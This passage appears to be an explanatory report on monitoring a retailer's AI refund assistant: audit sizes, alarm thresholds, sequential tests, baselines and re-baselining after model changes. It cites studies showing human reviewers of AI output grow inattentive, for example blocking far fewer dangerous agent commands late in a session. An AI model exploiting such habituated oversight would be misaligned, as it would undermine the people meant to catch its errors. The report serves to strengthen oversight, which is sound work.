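With an alarm at 7 errors, the retailer has an 80% chance of noticing a rise in the error rate to 3% within the first full month, but it would probably miss a rise to 2%. The same 300 checks would take 15 days if the retailer audited 10% of the unreviewed requests, and six days if it audited 25%. The retailer could start with a high audit rate and reduce it as results accumulate.

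The absence of an alarm doesn't confirm that the assistant meets its tolerance. With 3 errors in 300 checks, the upper confidence bound on the error rate is 2.6%, within the 3% tolerance, but with 4 errors it is just over 3%. An assistant with a true error rate of 1% has only about a 65% chance of making 3 errors or fewer. The retailer may need to combine two or three months of audits before it can confirm again that the threshold keeps errors within the tolerance.

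The audit also has to be thorough, which is difficult when errors are rare. In the experiment from *Counting the Bandages*, the reviewers were instances of an AI model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, so the results are not direct evidence about people. When the model had information that 2% of the drafts contained errors, it looked nothing up in three-quarters of cases. With one lookup per draft it caught 32% of the errors, and with nine it caught all of them. If the retailer's auditors caught only a third of errors, a true rate of 3% would look like 1%, a risk that blind checking reduces.

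### Reviewers learn to approve

Reviewers may also behave differently once the system has a good record. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a controlled experiment on automation bias by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, so that the system would seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

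| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings with right suggestions | Correct ratings with wrong suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The first ten cases resemble a baseline period that goes well. But all the radiologists saw them, so the experiment can't show how much of the effect came from the trust built up during those cases.

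Other studies have found smaller effects. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used paid online workers with no stake in the task. Three of the nine tested experts on work they really do and found much weaker bias. All four studies that found no bias also tested experts on work they really do. Dratsch's radiologists, however, followed many wrong suggestions even though they were experts at a familiar kind of task. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that controlled studies mostly use artificial tasks and indirect measures, so records from real work are a useful addition, though harder to interpret.

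The best such records come from software development. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public projects, and split each person's reviews into an early and a late half.

| | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews that approved the code (early and late halves) | 30.1% | 36.8% |
| Reviews that approved the code (first and last tenths by experience) | 27.9% | 42.4% |
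| Comments per review (first and last tenths) | 1.01 | 0.79 |

The increase in the first row is the safer estimate because it compares the same people. The last tenth may include more reviews by the busiest reviewers. Among individuals, 52% approved more over time, 28% approved less and 20% stayed the same.

The team found no sign that reviewers had become more lenient in general. In the same projects, approval of code written by people fell from 37.8% in January 2025 to 29.1% in June, while approval of agents' code rose. All four main agents received updates that year, so reviewers may have been right to trust them more, but the team had no measure of code quality to check this. The team interprets the fall in comments as a sign of less careful inspection. That is plausible but not conclusive, because reviewers also have less to comment on when the code is good.

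An Anthropic experiment avoids this problem by using commands known to be dangerous. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 1,053 paid testers approved or blocked actions by Claude Code, the company's coding agent, during coding sessions. In each session, one approval request showed a clearly dangerous command. Testers blocked 13.6% of these commands overall, but the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests.

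These figures need some caution because Anthropic published them to support replacing manual approval with an automatic check. The testers were also not working on their own projects, and those who reached 50 requests may have been the ones who read least carefully from the start. Still, the fall from 17% to 5% within one session suggests that repeated approval can quickly reduce attention.

The number and size of the decisions may also matter. In ordinary use, Claude Code's users approve 97% of requests for single actions but reject 39% of the plans it proposes. This suggests that people scrutinize a few substantial decisions more closely than a long series of small ones. The gap doesn't reflect attention alone, since most single actions are probably safe and people may reject a plan because they prefer another approach.

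Users can approve more actions automatically and still supervise the work. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users automatically approved all of Claude Code's actions in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with 750 sessions. But the experienced users also interrupted it in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. Experienced users seem to have moved from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in. The accounts were at most five months old, so users with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day and weren't typical.

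A rising approval rate is therefore poor evidence that the refund assistant is improving. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to finish. If staff stop reading the cases but keep approving them, a retailer that uses those approvals as labels may lower its threshold as a result.

### When only the hard cases are left

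In the first weeks, reviewers saw every kind of request, and the assistant was wrong on 8% of them. With a threshold of 0.95, it is wrong on 12.7% of the requests they see. If the retailer later lowers the threshold to 0.80, reviewers see only the 100 least certain requests a day, and the assistant is wrong on 27% of them.

A higher error rate could keep reviewers alert. The AI reviewers in *Counting the Bandages* checked more when they knew errors were more common. But hard requests also take more effort to verify, and people defer to AI more when its output is difficult to check, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education. The review adds that showing the reasons for an output does not reliably help and can increase trust in a wrong one. There is no good evidence on which effect would be stronger for refunds.

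Of the 38 wrong answers that reach staff each day, about 4 get through if reviewers catch 90% and about 11 if they catch 70%. That drop in the catch rate adds more errors than a rise in the error rate above the threshold from 1% to 3%. The retailer should therefore have someone blindly recheck a random sample of reviewed requests as well as unreviewed ones. It should also remeasure how long a review takes, because the original €4 estimate may come from a mix with many easy requests.

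To keep reviewers attentive, Yu, Jia and colleagues suggest rotating them, rechecking any reviewer's long runs of approvals, and showing reviewers changes in their approval rate next to the defects found later, but they did not test these measures. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that the strength and persistence of automation bias seem to vary with the task, the interface and who is accountable, so a retailer would have to test any remedy on its own staff.

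### Hand-offs can change the cases themselves

When an agent works in several steps, handing one step to a person or another model changes what happens next. *ReDAct* (Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues, 2026) studied this with agents that use a small, cheap language model for most steps and switch to a larger one when the small model's uncertainty score is above the threshold.

To set the threshold, the team ran the small model alone on 100 tasks and recorded its uncertainty at every step. It then chose the value that would have triggered an average of five hand-offs to the larger model per task. For comparison, it tried handing off steps at random, with a fixed probability meant to give the same average. The table shows the results with hand-offs turned on, as ranges across pairs of models and measures of uncertainty.

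| Environment | Planned calls per task | Actual calls, uncertainty threshold | Actual calls, random |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household chores) | 5 | 2.9 to 3.7 | 2.7 to 3.7 |
| MiniGrid (a grid with a key and a locked door) | 5 | 3.5 to 5.1 | 4.5 to 4.7 |

Piatrashyn and colleagues explain that a call to the larger model changes the small model's uncertainty at later steps. For example, a stuck agent becomes less and less certain, so rescuing it early may prevent several later calls. This can't be the whole explanation, because random hand-offs, which don't depend on uncertainty, also fell short. The tasks must also have taken fewer steps than in the calibration runs, either because the larger model helped finish them sooner or because the test tasks were easier.

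The threshold still worked well. In one ALFWorld test, it raised the success rate from 68% to 81%, about the same as using the larger model for every step (78%). Piatrashyn and colleagues therefore consider the discrepancy minor. But an organisation that hands steps to people would have badly overestimated its staffing needs if it got 26% to 43% fewer hand-offs than planned, and in another setting there could be more hand-offs than planned.

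They suggest setting the threshold during a warm-up period with hand-offs already turned on, and adjusting it until the average number of calls is right. They did not test this, but it addresses the cause directly. It controls only the workload, so to control the error rate, an organisation would also need to check cases from the warm-up.

The refund assistant's operators could choose a provisional threshold from silent operation, run the assistant for a few weeks with staff taking over uncertain requests, and then set the final threshold from checked cases in that second period. The second period matters most if staff can take over partway through a request, for example to ask the customer for a better photograph. Dishonest customers may also learn which claims get paid without review and send more of them, and a silent trial could not have included those additional claims.

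### Frozen and rolling baselines

Once the system is live, the retailer has to decide whether to compare new results with a frozen baseline, which stays as it was at launch, or a rolling one, which covers only a recent period, such as the last month.

A frozen baseline can keep triggering warnings about a harmless change. Suppose customers learn to include their order numbers, so the share of requests scoring at least 0.95 rises permanently from 40% to 45%. If the retailer flags any day when the share is more than two standard deviations from the original 40%, it will flag about six days in ten from then on. Staff would soon ignore the warnings. AWS therefore recommends rolling baselines, with weekly windows for agents that developers change often and monthly or longer ones for stable agents.

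A rolling baseline can hide a slow decline in accuracy. If the error rate above the threshold rises by 0.2 percentage points a month, it goes from 1% to 3% in ten months. With 300 audit checks a month, the expected number of errors rises by only 0.6 each month, which is too little to notice. Compared with the launch period, though, the expected number has tripled after ten months, from 3 to 9.

The retailer can use a rolling baseline for coverage, tool use and the number of hand-offs, because it tracks these mainly to notice sudden changes and plan staffing. But it should compare the error rate with a fixed baseline and with the tolerance, which shouldn't change with recent behaviour. Before accepting a new normal level for coverage, the retailer should also check that the audited error rate hasn't risen at the same time.

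### Control charts and repeated looks

Factories have long used control charts to separate real changes from chance. In Phase I of using a chart, a team reviews an initial period, investigates unusual results, and calculates a normal level and limits from the results it considers typical. In Phase II, it compares each new result with those limits without recalculating them. If the team discards every unusual day in Phase I, the limits will be too narrow, so it should leave out only days whose unusual results have a known cause, such as a system failure.

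The traditional limit is three standard deviations from the average. For 300 checks at a 1% error rate, the average is 3 errors and the standard deviation is about 1.7, so the limit is about 8.2 and the alarm goes off at 9 errors. As the alarm table shows, this limit gives very few false alarms but misses a rise to 3% nearly half the time in any one month.

The limits can be badly wrong if Phase I has little data. The retailer's 1% comes from 4 errors in 400 requests, which is compatible with a true rate from about 0.3% to 2.5%. If the true rate was 2% from the start, an alarm at 7 errors would go off in 39% of months although nothing had changed. If it was 0.5%, it could quadruple to 2% and the alarm would still not go off in 61% of months. Checking four times as many requests would roughly halve this uncertainty. The retailer can also test directly whether the error rate exceeds its 3%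 tolerance, which doesn't require estimating the normal rate.

Repeated checks also make a false alarm more likely. With an alarm at 7 errors, a stable assistant has a 3.3% chance of a false alarm each month and about a 33% chance of at least one over a year. False alarms become even more common if staff look at the running total every day and stop when it seems high.

A sequential test allows for repeated looks in advance. The retailer starts with a running value of 1 and updates it after each audited request. It multiplies the value by 0.97/0.99 if the assistant was right and by 0.03/0.01, or 3, if it was wrong. These factors compare how likely each result is at error rates of 3% and 1%. If the true rate is 1%, the average factor is exactly

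$$0.99\times\frac{0.97}{0.99}+0.01\times 3=1$$

The value therefore doesn't grow on average. A theorem called Ville's inequality shows that its chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20, however often the retailer looks at it. If the true rate is 3% from the start, the value reaches 20 after about 230 to 310 checks on average, or roughly a month at 10 a day.

This test is slow to detect a problem that starts later. After several good months, the value may be so close to zero that it takes many errors to bring it back up. A CUSUM (cumulative sum) chart avoids this by resetting the value to 1 whenever it falls below 1. With the alarm still at 20, it detects a rise from 1% to 3% after about 190 checks on average, or 19 days. But the retailer gives up the 5% limit on false alarms and can expect a false alarm roughly every nine months. A higher alarm level would make false alarms rarer but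 detection slower.

### When to start again

Some changes make the old baseline unusable, so the retailer shouldn't wait for them to show up on a chart. These include changes to the assistant, its users and its reviewers, as well as outside changes such as a new mix of requests.

| Change | Example | What the retailer can still use |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | The provider retires the old one | Correct decisions for past requests, but not the old scores or error rates |
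| New prompt | The assistant gets new instructions about damaged goods | The same, unless the returns policy has also changed |
| New tool | The assistant can now close customer accounts | No evidence about account closures |
| New kind of user | Business customers start using the assistant | No evidence about their requests |
| New review screen or team | Staff can approve with one click | The assistant's error rates, but not the reviewers' |

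*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends increasing an agent's authority separately for each class of action, because evidence about one class does not transfer to another. A year of accurate refunds wouldn't justify letting the assistant close accounts on its own.

A new model version may not require an entirely new set of labels. Staff have already recorded the correct decisions for the original 1,000 requests, so the retailer can run the new version on them and set a provisional threshold the same day. It should add recent requests from the review queue and the audit sample, weighted to reflect the current mix.

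Providers, as well as the retailer, can decide when such a change happens. They retire old versions of hosted models, so an organisation may have to switch even if its current system works well. They can also change how people supervise a system. On 7 August 2026, Anthropic announced that from 14 August, new Claude Code sessions on several plans would use an automatic check by default instead of asking users to approve each action. Users who had already chosen a default could keep it. If a team switched, a later fall in rejected actions would partly reflect the new procedure, so its old approval records would no longer be a useful baseline.

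With a week's notice, the retailer could run a new version silently alongside the old one. At a threshold of 0.95 and similar coverage, the new version would handle about 1,400 requests alone that week. Staff would need to check about 43 of these a day to reach 300 before the switch. If they can't, the retailer should have people review more of the new version's decisions after the switch, until it has enough checks to set a new threshold.
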